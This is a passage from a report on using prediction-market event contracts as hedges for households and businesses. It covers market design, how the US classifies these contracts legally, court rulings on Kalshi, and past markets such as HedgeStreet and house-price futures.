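Paying interest on collateral should help most with rare events. A seller of protection against a 2% risk has to tie up nearly $1 to earn a few cents. Suppose the contract lasts a year and a risk-neutral seller could earn 4% elsewhere. The table shows the lowest price the seller would accept if the exchange pays no interest and if it pays 3.25%.

| Chance of the event | Price without interest | Loading | Price with 3.25% interest | Loading |
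|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.231 | 15% | $0.206 | 3% |
| 5% | $0.087 | 73% | $0.057 | 14% |
| 2% | $0.058 | 188% | $0.027 | 36% |

Locked-up money could therefore explain much of why longshots are overpriced far from settlement, but not the heavy losses in the last few days before it. The remedy already exists, and it costs little for an exchange that can invest its customers' deposits safely. Tupikova reported that Kalshi asked to let a few large traders post less than full collateral. That change could help in the same way, because the firms that sell to small hedgers would have less money tied up.

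Market makers could also quote only when a customer asks, as they do in Kalshi's on-demand service. They then don't have to watch every resort all autumn, or leave offers standing for a better-informed trader to accept after the forecast changes. This suits a market with ten customers a year, but competition may be weak because the customer has no public price to compare with the quote. A worker with $6,000 would still be about $80 better off after buying 1,000 contracts at $0.30, so a lone seller could charge a 50% loading and keep the customer. Requiring at least two or three firms to answer each request would give the worker some protection.

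Pooling many places into one contract attracts more buyers but makes the hedge fit each of them less well. Suppose a contract on late openings across a whole region has a correlation of 0.75 with one worker's losses and a loading of 10%. By the earlier approximation, a worker with $12,000 gains about $20 from it. A contract on the worker's own resort might fit perfectly, but at the thin market's pre-tax loading of 32%, the worker gains only about $3. If the regional contract's correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.75, it is worth little more to the worker than the local one. Regional contracts therefore make sense where neighbouring resorts share the same weather, but much less sense where some can make artificial snow and others can't.

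Linking related contracts can save money without making the hedge fit worse. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (Jerfy, 2026) lists the splitting of trade across contract thresholds among the limitations of prediction markets. The earlier ladder for delays of one, two, three and four weeks has this problem. Four separate sponsored market makers, each with *b* at 8,000, could lose about $79,000 in total, because a four-week delay triggers every contract. But the ladder covers only five outcomes (no delay, or a delay of one, two, three or four weeks), and a single market maker that prices all five together could lose at most about $28,000. The first buyer of any one contract pays the same as with separate market makers, and an order on one rung updates the prices of the others.

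This works because a four-week delay is also a three-week delay, so the rungs are logically connected. Delays at two different resorts are not, so linking their markets requires an estimate of how often both open late, and the market maker loses money if the estimate is wrong.

Software that updates quotes whenever a new forecast appears could cut the cost of watching thousands of small markets. Exchanges can also reward traders for posting offers. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, from 2024, required participants to quote prices in designated contracts during specified hours. These duties help a ski worker only if the resort's contract is designated, and they don't stop a lift manager from trading on inside knowledge.

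Narrower spreads may also not reach the people who most need them. Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, simulated 320 markets in which market-maker programmes, incentives and automated quoting narrowed spreads on average, but slower traders benefited least when news broke. The simulation's design allowed for this result, so it suggests what to measure on a real exchange but doesn't prove that the same thing happens there. A worker who buys in September and holds until the mountain opens would hardly be affected, but one who tries to buy after a bad forecast in November would be trading against programs that had already reacted to it.

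## Whether the law treats the contract as gambling, insurance or a derivative

The tax on the ski worker's payout depends on whether the law treats the contract as an investment or a bet. Much else depends on this too, including whether anyone may sell the worker the contract. Under American law, it might count as insurance, gambling or a derivative, which is a financial contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat.

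| | Insurance | Gambling | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may buy | Someone who would lose from the event | Adults, where the state allows it | Anyone, on a registered exchange |
| What the holder must prove | A loss | Nothing | Nothing |
| Most the holder can collect | The size of the loss | Whatever the bet wins | Whatever the position limit allows |
| Main supervisor | A state insurance department | A state gambling regulator | The CFTC |

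A bet, an insurance policy or a derivative could each promise $2,000 if the mountain opens late. The oldest way to tell them apart is to ask what the buyer stands to lose.

### Betting on strangers' lives

In eighteenth-century London, people could buy insurance on a stranger's life, and they used such policies to bet on sick politicians and prisoners facing execution. In 1765 speculators bet on how many of about 800 German migrants, stranded in the city without food or shelter, would die within a week.

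Parliament responded with the Life Assurance Act 1774, complaining in the preamble of "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act voided any insurance on a life or other event in which the buyer had no interest. Lawyers call the required interest an insurable interest. A policy also had to name the person it was for, and that person could collect no more than the value of their interest. The Act did not cover ships and cargoes, which had their own rules.

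Under these rules, the ski worker could have insured $2,000 of wages but couldn't have collected $4,000 by buying twice as much cover. The golf worker, who gains from a late opening, couldn't have bought any cover. The Act also applied well beyond lives and wages. In 1778 an English court refused to enforce a policy that paid out if the Chevalier d'Éon, a French diplomat whose sex the public gossiped about, turned out to be a woman.

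Courts later loosened the rule. An English court decided in 1854 that the buyer of a life policy needs an interest in the insured life only on the day of purchase. In 1911 the US Supreme Court let a man who needed money for an operation sell his life policy to his surgeon. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes still condemned policies that strangers take out on someone's life, because they give the buyer "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end".

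The requirement of an insurable interest is meant to discourage gambling and to stop people from profiting by causing harm. The second purpose matters a great deal for a contract on one person's life or one airport's flights. It hardly matters for a contract on snow or other weather, so the only remaining objection to such a contract is that it is gambling.

The rule for futures trading is different. A speculator who would lose nothing from a bad harvest can legally trade wheat futures, provided the trade takes place on a federally supervised exchange. Many nineteenth-century courts, however, treated a futures trade as a wager if both sides meant only to settle the difference in cash, and states tried for decades to apply their gambling laws to commodity exchanges. According to the CFTC's June 2026 proposal, Congress created the agency in 1974 partly to replace this patchwork, after a senator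 warned that separate state regulation could lead to "total chaos".

### When a contract counts as insurance

American states regulate insurance. New York's definition is typical in requiring that the event harm an interest of the person who gets paid. In 2000 the state's insurance department decided that weather derivatives weren't insurance, because they pay whether or not the holder suffers a loss. A company that sells insurance needs a state licence and enough reserves to pay claims, and it often needs approval for its policy wording and prices.

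Congress created the opposite problem in 2010, after the financial crisis, when it gave the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps, a class of derivative that banks had mostly traded in private. The definition of a swap includes any contract whose payment depends on "an event or contingency associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Read literally, the definition covers an ordinary fire insurance policy.

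In 2012 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and bonds, adopted a safe harbour that keeps insurance out of the definition. Its general test has four main conditions:

- The beneficiary must have an insurable interest, and carry the risk of loss, for the whole life of the contract.
- The loss must occur and the beneficiary must prove it, and the payment can't exceed the value of the interest.
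- Nobody may trade the contract separately from the insured interest.
- The provider must generally be a company or public body that insurance law recognises, and state or federal law must treat the product as insurance.

Familiar products such as life, health and property insurance need to satisfy only the condition about the provider.

An event contract that anyone can buy fails the general test for the insurance safe harbour. The buyer doesn't have to be at risk of a loss, the contract pays without proof of one, and the holder can sell it to someone else. Falling outside the safe harbour doesn't automatically make a contract a swap, but it removes the easiest argument that the contract is insurance. If the contract is a swap, the 2010 law bars states from regulating it as insurance.

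Asking buyers for a payslip or a concert ticket would partly restore the 1774 Act's requirement that they have a stake in the event. An exchange could probably do this without becoming an insurer, as long as the payout still depended only on the opening date and holders could still trade the contract. If it also demanded proof of lost wages and banned resale, it would be selling something very close to an insurance policy and might need an insurer's licence. The law therefore leaves an exchange much less room to remove basis risk than to check who buys.

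The same risk can also change legal category as it passes from one party to another. Osasuna needed an insurable interest in its own relegation to insure against it, but the traders who took on some of that risk through Kalshi didn't need one.

### The economic-purpose test

From 1974 to 2000, an exchange had to show the CFTC that each new futures contract wouldn't be contrary to the public interest. The agency took this to mean that the contract had to serve an economic purpose. The test in its 1975 guideline was whether commercial users could reasonably expect to hedge with the contract, or use its prices, more than occasionally. A ski resort would have counted as a commercial user, but the guideline wasn't written for individual workers such as the resort's lift staff.

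The economic purpose test was easy to pass, and according to the CFTC, no contract ever failed it. The agency approved contracts on consumer prices in 1985, catastrophe insurance in 1992, North Dakota spring wheat yields in 1995 and Atlanta temperatures in 1999.

Some people thought the test was unnecessary even then. In 1976 a committee advising the CFTC argued that a futures market with plenty of trading can be expected to help the economy, unless it has a flaw, and that unsuccessful contracts usually just go untraded. That argument was reasonable for grain and interest rates, whose prices guide what businesses produce and store, but it is much less convincing for football parlays.

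In 2000, Congress repealed the test, so exchanges no longer have to show that anybody would hedge with a contract before listing it. Congress also let them certify their own contracts, which they can now list on the next business day.

A contract can be banned even after regulators find that it is useful for hedging. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the opening-weekend box-office revenue of the film *Takers*. It found that they could be used for hedging because profits in the film industry depend directly on box-office revenue. The studios objected, and Congress banned all box-office contracts the following month, before anyone had traded one. The approval still helps supporters of personal hedging, because it listed snowfall at particular places and unemployment claims among the measures on which exchanges already sold contracts.

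### From elections to the 2026 rule

The same 2010 law lets the CFTC block an event contract it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity unlawful under federal or state law. Congress left "gaming" undefined. In the Senate's only recorded discussion of the provision, Dianne Feinstein wanted the CFTC to be able to treat a contract as gaming if people used it mainly to speculate. Blanche Lincoln, the provision's author, said contracts on events such as the Super Bowl would be "used solely for gambling". In April 2026 Lincoln, by then running a policy consultancy, wrote to the CFTC that the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value" because of its effect on advertising, clothing sales and hotels.

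The CFTC has used this power twice, both times against election contracts. In 2012 it refused to let an exchange called Nadex list them, partly because it considered the economic effects of an election too unpredictable for anyone to use the contracts as a hedge. This argument about basis risk has some force for a company that fears a change in economic policy, but it is much weaker for a worker on a programme that one party has promised to end. In June 2026 the CFTC wrote that it now believed the reasoning in the 2012 order was incorrect.

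In 2023 the CFTC refused Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress because it found that they involved gaming and activity that was unlawful under state law, according to Steptoe's *Proposed CFTC Event Contract Rule Creates Uncertainty*. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge ruled that the contracts involved neither, since an election isn't a game and trading on its outcome isn't an unlawful act in the election itself. An appeals court let Kalshi go ahead on 2 October, a month before the presidential election, according to Ward's *CFTC “Special Rule” Interpretation Led to an October Surprise* (2024). The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025, after the change of president, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

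Kalshi won because the judge ruled that its contracts fell outside the listed activities, so the court never had to decide whether they were in the public interest or whether anyone could really hedge with them.

In 2024 the CFTC proposed a much stricter rule, which would have treated whole categories of contract as contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that proposal in February 2026, published a more permissive one in June and approved the final rule on 4 December. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a two-step test. The agency first asks whether a contract involves one of the listed activities. If it does, the agency decides whether the contract is contrary to the public interest, weighing benefits such as hedging and price discovery against the risks of manipulation and inside information. A review must begin within 10 days of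 the contract's listing and can last up to 90 days.

The rule also narrows what it means for a contract to involve an activity. According to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, something that happens in the activity must determine the payout. By that definition, a contract on hotel prices in the Super Bowl's host city wouldn't involve gaming, even though the game raises those prices. A hotel cleaner who depends on big events for extra shifts might prefer this contract to one on the score, because it follows the local economy more closely.

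The agency therefore considers hedging value only for contracts that have already raised a concern. A snowfall contract involves none of the listed activities, so the agency never asks who might use it. It would ask this about a football contract, and a claim that stadium bars could hedge with the contract may help it pass. Posner and Weyl's test, by contrast, would apply to every new product.

The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so the 2011 rule that it amends stays in force until at least February 2027. According to Gayed, a separate proposal published on 3 December would restrict advertising, credit-card payments, promotions by undisclosed paid influencers, "risk-free" bonuses and bookmaker-style displays of odds. Most of these restrictions would protect small traders, including hedgers who might otherwise drift into betting. The credit-card restriction would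 make hedging harder for a ski worker who has little cash in October, though a hedge bought at credit-card interest rates would often be a poor bargain.

### Small-stakes exemptions

Two research markets have operated for years without registering as exchanges. CFTC staff gave each a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement if the market keeps to certain terms. The Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa's business school runs for teaching and research, got its first letter in 1992. The market limits each trader to $500. PredictIt, a non-profit political market, got its letter in 2014, with limits of $850 per trader in each contract and 5,000 traders per contract.

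CFTC staff tried to withdraw PredictIt's permission in 2022, but a federal appeals court kept the market open while traders challenged the decision. In July 2025 the staff issued a new letter that raised the limit to $3,500 and dropped the cap on the number of traders.

The cover that a limited stake can buy depends on the contract's price.

| Price for each $1 of cover | $500 limit | $850 limit | $3,500 limit |
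|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $10,000 | $17,000 | $70,000 |
| $0.22 | $2,270 | $3,860 | $15,900 |
| $0.60 | $830 | $1,420 | $5,830 |

The ski worker's hedge costs $440, which is within even the smallest limit. But limits on stakes restrict protection most for likely events and least for long shots, on which gamblers tend to lose the largest share of their money.

They also do the most damage to the most valuable hedges. Suppose a worker has $24,000 and a relative risk aversion of 3, and faces the same odds and price as in the ski example. With a $500 limit, the worker can get about four-fifths of the benefit of the best hedge if the possible loss is $5,000, but only about a third if it is $15,000.

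A limit also applies to sellers. To raise the $156,000 deposit that covers 100 ski workers, the market needs at least 184 sellers if the limit is $850 each, or 312 if it is $500. It would be hard to attract that many to a small market on one resort's snow. Neither research market could list such a contract, because their permissions cover only politics and economic indicators.

The futures market offers a better model, in which regulators limit speculators' positions in some commodities but exempt businesses that can show they are hedging. An event-contract exchange could let anyone stake up to $500 and let people who send in a payslip or a mortgage statement stake more. Sellers would need a higher limit too. Checking these documents would add some cost, but only for customers whose possible losses are large enough to make it worthwhile.

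### Why the states object

Most of the legal conflict since 2025 has been about sport. States decide what gambling to allow, and their definitions of it can be very broad. New York's definition covers staking something of value on a future event outside one's control in return for a prize. Read literally, that includes a snowfall contract. Some states make exceptions, such as Washington, whose law excludes genuine business transactions, including commodity futures and agreements to compensate someone for a loss caused by chance.

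Kalshi began listing sports contracts in January 2025. Two months later Nevada's gambling regulator ordered it to stop offering sports and election contracts in the state and threatened civil or criminal action. Kalshi sued, arguing that its contracts were swaps, which only the CFTC may regulate. Similar cases followed elsewhere, and 39 other states and the District of Columbia supported Nevada in the appeal.

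Three federal appeals courts have answered the question, each at an early stage of the case, when the judges had to decide who was likely to win.

The Third Circuit ruled for Kalshi against New Jersey. According to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, the court concluded that contracts on sports results are probably swaps because those results can have financial, economic or commercial consequences. The court also treated the case as being about trading on federally supervised exchanges, while New Jersey treated it as being about sports gambling in general. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi’s Sports Contract Cases Turn on Three Textual Hurdles* describes this difference as one of the main reasons courts disagree. Federal law has governed such exchange trading since 1974, but states have governed gambling for much longer.

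The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result on 28 August 2026 in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad*. The judges agreed that states can't regulate swaps traded on a registered exchange, but held that Kalshi's sports contracts were probably bets, not swaps. They distinguished an event from its outcome. Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet* explains that the Super Bowl is an event with economic consequences, but which team wins is only an outcome.

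The court's second reason was that the CFTC's 2011 rule forbids exchanges to list contracts that involve gaming, so Kalshi shouldn't have listed them at all. The CFTC disagrees, and says the rule only lets it review contracts one at a time. Judge Kenneth Lee agreed with the result. He thought the law passed by Congress seemed to give the agency a choice about gaming contracts, but he saw no need to settle this while the 2011 rule was in force.

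On 25 September, in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), the Sixth Circuit went further against Kalshi in cases from Ohio and Tennessee. It held that the company hadn't shown that its sports contracts were swaps, and added that even if they were, federal law wouldn't displace the two states' gambling laws.

Kalshi's legal argument seems to imply that every licensed sportsbook in the country has been breaking federal law. Small customers may trade swaps only on a registered exchange, and if a bet on the Super Bowl is a swap when Kalshi sells it, the same bet looks like a swap when a casino sells it. The definition of a swap needed an exception for insurance in 2012 for much the same reason. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the CFTC took licensed sportsbooks out of the definition and proposed writing event contracts into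 it.

The exception removes the absurd result, but it also shows that whether a contract counts as a "swap" now depends little on what the contract does. The law would treat a $20 stake on the same team as a derivative on one app and a bet on another.

The new rules may not persuade the courts that have ruled against Kalshi, and only Congress or the Supreme Court can settle the question for the whole country. The December rule weakens the Ninth Circuit's second reason, because it replaces what the judges read as a ban on gaming contracts with a case-by-case test. It doesn't affect the first reason, and the Ninth Circuit held that judges could decide for themselves what counts as a swap. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The CFTC's best reply is that Congress told it and the SEC to define the term further, which gives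 it more authority here than an agency usually has. In Ohio and Tennessee, even a successful redefinition wouldn't be enough, because the Sixth Circuit would let the states apply their gambling laws to swaps too.

### Snow, jobs and football

A snowfall contract is easier to defend legally than a football contract in all of these courts, because heavy snow, or the lack of it, directly costs people money. The three appeals rulings were about sport, and the CFTC points out that exchanges it supervises have long listed weather contracts without controversy.

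Contracts on unemployment or inflation have a second legal argument in their favour, because another part of the swap definition covers options based on rates, indices and "quantitative measures" and doesn't use the word "event". This argument would help if a court applied the Ninth Circuit's distinction mechanically, calling the monthly jobs report an event and the unemployment rate merely its outcome. A contract that pays if unemployment exceeds 5% fits the "quantitative measures" description well, as does one that pays if rainfall exceeds two inches. A resort's opening date is harder to describe as a measure, so the ski worker's contract depends more on how a court reads "event", although a late opening has obvious economic consequences.

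Election contracts are harder to classify. The Ninth Circuit sent the question of Kalshi's election contracts back to the lower court without deciding whether Nevada could ban them. An election has major economic consequences, but if the winner of a football match is only an outcome, a judge could say the same about the winner of an election. A public employee in Nevada whose job depends on the result can't yet be sure that an election contract would be a legal hedge.

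| Contract | Is it a swap? | Would the new CFTC rule call for a public-interest review? | Risk from state gambling law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall or rainfall | Very probably | No | Low |
| Unemployment or inflation | Very probably | No | Low |
| Election result | Disputed | Probably not, after the 2024 ruling | Moderate |
| Football result | Courts disagree | Yes | High |

The Sixth Circuit's second holding leaves a small risk for snow and unemployment contracts. If federal law doesn't displace Ohio's gambling laws even for swaps, a state with a broad definition of gambling could try to apply it to a weather contract. That seems unlikely while states are mainly concerned with sports betting, which they license and tax. Such a dispute would be hardest to resolve in Utah and Hawaii, which ban nearly all gambling and so offer exchanges no betting licence.

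Hedgers may suffer more from the indirect effects. Sport brought in 95% of Kalshi's revenue in 2025, according to the Ninth Circuit. An exchange that lost its sports business in a dozen states could keep listing snow contracts there, but it would have much less money for finding data, paying market makers and answering customers. A ski worker in Nevada might still be legally allowed to hedge but find nobody offering a decent price.

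None of these rulings depends on what the individual buyer stands to lose. If an Ohio bar owner buys contracts to hedge against the local basketball team missing the play-offs and a fan buys the same contracts for fun, the principle of the 1774 Act would allow the owner to insure the loss but exclude the fan. The Sixth Circuit's decision allows Ohio to treat both purchases as gambling, while the Third Circuit's treats both as derivatives.

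### Britain and the European Union

British law defines betting broadly enough to cover almost any event, and a company that offers such bets needs a licence from the Gambling Commission. Customers have been able to enforce winning bets in court since 2007, while the 1774 Act still applies to insurance. European financial law can make a weather hedge harder to sell than a football bet. The European Union's main law on financial markets classes cash-settled derivatives on climatic variables, inflation and other official statistics as financial instruments. In 2018 the EU's markets regulator temporarily banned firms from selling binary options, which pay a fixed sum or nothing, to ordinary customers because most buyers were losing money. National regulators, including Britain's in 2019, then adopted lasting bans. A short-term yes-or-no contract on rainfall or inflation would probably fall under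 those bans, so firms may be barred from selling households the contracts they could most plausibly use as hedges.

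## What people did when such markets were open to them

HedgeStreet, the first prediction market that the CFTC approved, opened in 2004 with contracts small enough for households. Its history, and that of later markets in house prices and hurricanes, is a rough test of whether people will use such markets to hedge once the law allows it.

### HedgeStreet

On 18 February 2004, the CFTC (2004) approved HedgeStreet, which planned to let members trade with one another online without a broker. Its yes-or-no contracts, called Hedgelets, paid $10. In a letter to the company that July, staff of the CFTC (2004) listed contracts on gold, gasoline, currencies, mortgage rates and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, and noted that an ordinary gold futures contract covered about $30,000 of metal. HedgeStreet opened in October and asked individuals for a first deposit of $500, according to PLANSPONSOR's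 *HedgeStreet Offers Online 'Hedgelets' Product* (2004).

Some of these contracts suited household risks. For example, a family about to take out a mortgage could have bought protection against a rise in interest rates. But by December HedgeStreet was also selling daily contracts on gold and three exchange rates, which seem unlikely to have been useful for hedging wages.

The exchange soon began to make trading cheaper. In May 2005 it cut the opening deposit to $100 and introduced a price schedule for active traders, according to *Notices* (2005), published by Nadex, the company HedgeStreet later became. In July it lowered fees on trades of up to 30 Hedgelets, dropped a quarterly maintenance-fee plan, extended a free-trading offer and expanded the benefits for market makers. It also kept adding contracts, including some on diesel, natural gas, California gasoline, and corn and soybean harvests.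 These changes suggest that the exchange was short of both customers and offers to trade, though new exchanges often run promotions.

Thirty Hedgelets could pay at most $300, about what a driver who buys 50 gallons a month would lose if gasoline rose by a dollar a gallon for six months. For someone with $24,000, that is 1.25% of their wealth, and a hedge with the ski worker's odds and loading isn't worth buying below 4%. HedgeStreet also had contracts on house prices, where a household can lose much more, but an owner would have needed 4,000 of them to cover a $40,000 fall.

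In 2006 the exchange raised the maximum payout on some contracts, including those on consumer prices, to as much as $100. It replaced its California gasoline contracts with contracts on wholesale gasoline, whose price is one step further from what drivers pay. It also moved its trading platform to the Chicago Board Options Exchange. On 14 August it listed contracts on hurricane damage, according to Nadex's *Notices* (2006).

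The hurricane contracts paid $100 if an official estimate of a storm's damage fell within a stated range, such as $25 million to $50 million. GlobalCapital's *Online Exchange Launches Hurricane Options* reported low trading in the first week. HedgeStreet's chief market strategist pointed out that no hurricane was threatening the coast at the time. He also said the exchange had traditionally attracted retail investors and hoped the new contracts would bring in institutions. No hurricane made landfall in the United States that year. Even in a bad year, a storm's total damage would have been a poor guide to the damage to any one family's home.

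IG Group, a British company known for financial spread betting, bought HedgeStreet in 2007 and later renamed it Nadex. The contracts that survived were mostly short-term bets on share indexes, currencies and commodities, some lasting only five minutes. A few on economic figures such as jobless claims also survived, but those on house prices and hurricane damage did not. Crypto.com bought Nadex in 2022, and in December 2024 the exchange began selling contracts on the Super Bowl, a few weeks before Kalshi moved into sport.

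HedgeStreet could list almost anything but ended up with products for speculators, which fits Whitaker and Mazlish's view that few people want to hedge. But it had only about three years under its original owners, while VIX contracts took five or six years to catch on. Households that did want to hedge may also have found too few offers and given up.

The regulator's records can't settle this either. The CFTC publishes figures that separate commercial hedgers from other futures traders, based on reports of large positions. For HedgeStreet, CFTC staff set the reporting threshold at 125,000 contracts, or $1.25 million of possible payout. They reasoned, sensibly, that smaller positions were unlikely to be much use for manipulating a market, but the threshold also meant that no household hedger would ever appear in the reports.

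### House-price futures

In May 2006 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) launched futures on the S&P/Case-Shiller house-price indexes for ten American cities and on a composite of all ten. The indexes, which Shiller had helped to create, compare successive sales of the same house, so they don't rise just because more expensive houses sold that month. Each contract was worth $250 times the index. The Los Angeles index stood at about 270 that summer, so one contract covered roughly $67,500 of housing.

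The timing was very good for homeowners who wanted protection, because Los Angeles home prices fell by about 40% over the next three years. Yet trading stayed thin, and on many days nobody traded.

A household might have avoided these futures because traders have to settle gains and losses in cash every day. Suppose a family owns a $540,000 house in Los Angeles and sells eight contracts, enough to cover the house's full value. If the index rises from 270 to 280, the house gains $20,000 and the contracts lose $20,000. The family is no worse off on paper, but it has to find $20,000 in cash while its gain is tied up in the house. An event contract with full collateral avoids this problem, because the buyer can't lose more than the purchase price.

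The price of protection was another obstacle. House prices tend to move in the same direction for a year or more, so traders can often predict a fall. From the start, the futures prices implied that houses would get cheaper. Suppose the one-year contract trades at 255 when the index is 270, and the index then falls to 240. The family loses $60,000 on its house but gains only $30,000 on its eight contracts, because the contract price already reflected the other half of the fall.

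The market also lacked people to take the other side. Nearly everyone with a large stake in house prices already owns a house. Renters who hope to buy are the natural counterparties, since a rise in prices hurts them, but they seldom have tens of thousands of dollars to spare. Investors could do it, but they would want to be paid, especially in 2006.

MacroMarkets, a firm Shiller co-founded, tried to remove some of these obstacles. In 2009 it listed a pair of securities in New York, one that gained when the ten-city index rose and one that gained when it fell. People could buy them through an ordinary broker and faced no daily cash calls. The securities also attracted little money, and the firm wound them up within a year. This is stronger evidence of weak demand than the futures provided, because the product was simpler and the country had just been through a housing crash. It still isn't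 conclusive, because every security that gained from a fall needed a buyer for its opposite, and a homeowner could reasonably have thought in 2009 that the worst was over.

### Hurricane options for coastal households

Around 2008 a Florida company, Weather Risk Solutions, brought Hurricane Risk Landfall Options to a CME trading platform. It hoped coastal homeowners would use them to cover costs such as their home insurance deductible. Buyers chose a stretch of coast and paid into a shared pool. If the hurricane came ashore there, everyone holding options on that stretch divided the pool.

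This design doesn't need anyone to sell protection, which helps when everyone in a county fears the same storm. But early buyers can win only what other people have put in, so a small pool offers little cover. In a simple pool, the payout also depends on how much the neighbours stake. Suppose people stake $1 million in total, including $50,000 on Miami. A Miami family that stakes $500 would collect $10,000. If its neighbours then add another $50,000, the same stake would pay only $5,250. Weather Risk Solutions used an algorithm that raised the price of a place's options as people bought them, which reduced this problem but made the product harder to explain.

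The options attracted little trading and soon disappeared. An unfamiliar company had launched them during a financial crisis, on a platform that few homeowners used. Wagner's evidence on flood insurance suggests that they might have failed even with a better launch, because many coastal owners turn down subsidised cover that pays for actual damage.

### The hedges of 2026

There are more known cases of hedging on the new exchanges than on HedgeStreet, and most involve businesses. Kalshi counted more than 200 businesses that hedged in a single month (FitzGerald, 2026, *A Las Vegas Theater Chain Put $1,000 on Kalshi Against Hollywood*). The sums involved are reported for four cases.

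| Business | What it feared | Stake | What it got back | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Wishes, a Los Angeles ice-cream shop | Cool days | About $20 a day | Profits of up to $1,500 a month, later about $2,000 | The owners |
| Brenden Theaters, a cinema chain | Fewer than 60 film releases in a quarter | $1,000 set aside | Not known when the press covered it | The chain's chief operating officer |
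| The Jeffrey, a New York bar | A Knicks win, after promising free tabs | $5,000 | $13,514 | Kalshi and the odds before the game |
| An unnamed Los Angeles restaurant group | The Dodgers missing the World Series | $60,000 | Almost twice the stake | Kalshi |

Brenden Theaters asked Kalshi to open a market on how many films the studios would release. CBS News reported that the chain wanted to even out its revenue, which rises every summer and drops sharply in the autumn. A hedge can't even out a drop that comes every year, but the chain can prepare for it by saving some of its summer revenue. The contract protects only against an unusually short list of films, and the number of films is only a rough guide to ticket sales, because one hit can fill more seats than ten ordinary releases. A stake of $1,000 comes to about $143 for each of the chain's seven cinemas, so this looks more like an experiment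 than serious protection.

The Jeffrey, a bar in New York, hedged a risk created by its own promotion. Earlier in the basketball play-offs, it had offered customers a discount of 1% for each point by which the New York Knicks beat the bookmakers' expectations. The Knicks won by 37 points, and the promotion cost the bar roughly $4,000. Kalshi then approached the owner, Andy Freedman, and suggested a hedge, according to Moneywise's *A bar in NYC covered everyone's tabs after the Knicks won*. For the first game of the finals, the bar promised to pay tabs of up to $100 if the Knicks won. It bought contracts on a win at $0.37 each, and the Knicks won the game.

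The bar's payout minus its stake was $8,514, before the cost of any drinks, although *Prediction markets are now 'bespoke insurance' for businesses* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $8,500 as the profit after the bar had paid for the tabs. Nobody has published what the drinks cost. At one contract for each dollar at risk, the hedge was the right size if the tabs cost the bar about $13,500, which would mean at least 135 customers drinking up to the limit. If the tabs cost only $4,000, most of the position was a bet on the Knicks rather than a hedge.

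Kalshi (2026) called the $5,000 stake a "small premium" in a press release, though it was more than the earlier promotion had lost. If the Knicks lost, the bar expected a packed room to make up for the lost stake. Several other businesses have hedged promotions similarly. *Blanket Aims to Bring Kalshi Prediction Market Hedging to Small Businesses* (Breen) describes a mattress company that offered customers their money back if a particular couple won a television dating show. The firm running the promotion reportedly paid $2,500 for a position that could return about $55,000. These are hedges because the promise to customers exposes the business to a real loss. But the business could have avoided the risk for nothing by not making the promise, an option that a ski worker doesn't have.

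The Dodgers trade hedged something closer to an ordinary business risk. The restaurant group runs 25 bars, several of them near the baseball team's stadium, and play-off games bring in customers. The Dodgers lost in the round before the World Series, and the position returned almost twice the stake. If that return includes the stake itself, the group made a little under $60,000. Kalshi supplied the story and did not name the group. It gave no figure for the lost sales, so we can't tell how much of them the hedge covered.

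Some cases have turned out less well. Marketplace's *Could prediction markets be the new insurance?* (2026) describes a Native-owned farm near San Diego that lost its crops to consecutive heat waves. An online produce marketplace was trading on the farm's behalf, with "very different outcomes" from those at the ice-cream shop. A farm that can lose its crops has a much stronger reason to hedge than a bar running a promotion, so the farm's results deserve more attention than they have received.

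### Should a hedge make money every month?

The ice-cream shop's results are the most surprising. Jason Jiang, who owns it with his brother, told Marketplace that the trades had brought in a couple of thousand dollars a month since June. Waterhouse VC reported that the shop had staked about $20 a day since April.

The stake is a sensible size for a hedge. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the shop loses $120 on a cool day and that a 30-day month usually has five cool days. A fairly priced contract that pays $1 on a cool day then costs just under $0.17, so $20 buys 120 contracts. Their $120 payout would offset the shop's loss, as a hedge should.

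| Month | Lost sales | Result of the trades | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with 2 cool days | −$240 | −$360 | −$600 |
| Typical, with 5 cool days | −$600 | $0 | −$600 |
| Cool, with 10 cool days | −$1,200 | +$600 | −$600 |

A good hedge loses money in warm months, when the shop is busy, and makes money in cool ones. Over a year it should roughly break even before fees, or lose a little if the contracts are priced above their expected payout. A bet that makes a profit every month raises the shop's income without making it steadier.

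The reported profits are also too large for these stakes. To make $1,500 in a month on the contracts in the table, the shop would need 18 cool days. Such a profit would still be unlikely with cheaper contracts, which pay more per win. At $0.05, a $20 stake pays $400 on a cool day, so the shop would need six wins in a month when it should expect one or two. If the prices were fair, the chance of that would be about one in 300, and the chance of it happening several months in a row would be far smaller.

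So the figures need another explanation. The shop may stake much more than $20 on some days, the figures may describe its best months, or the brothers may be better at forecasting Los Angeles temperatures than the people they trade with. In the last case they are making money from speculation rather than buying insurance, and another shop that copied the trades without the skill should expect to lose money on average. Comparing the shop's daily sales with its daily trading results would show whether the trades work as a hedge, because a hedge should do best when sales are worst.

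### Blanket

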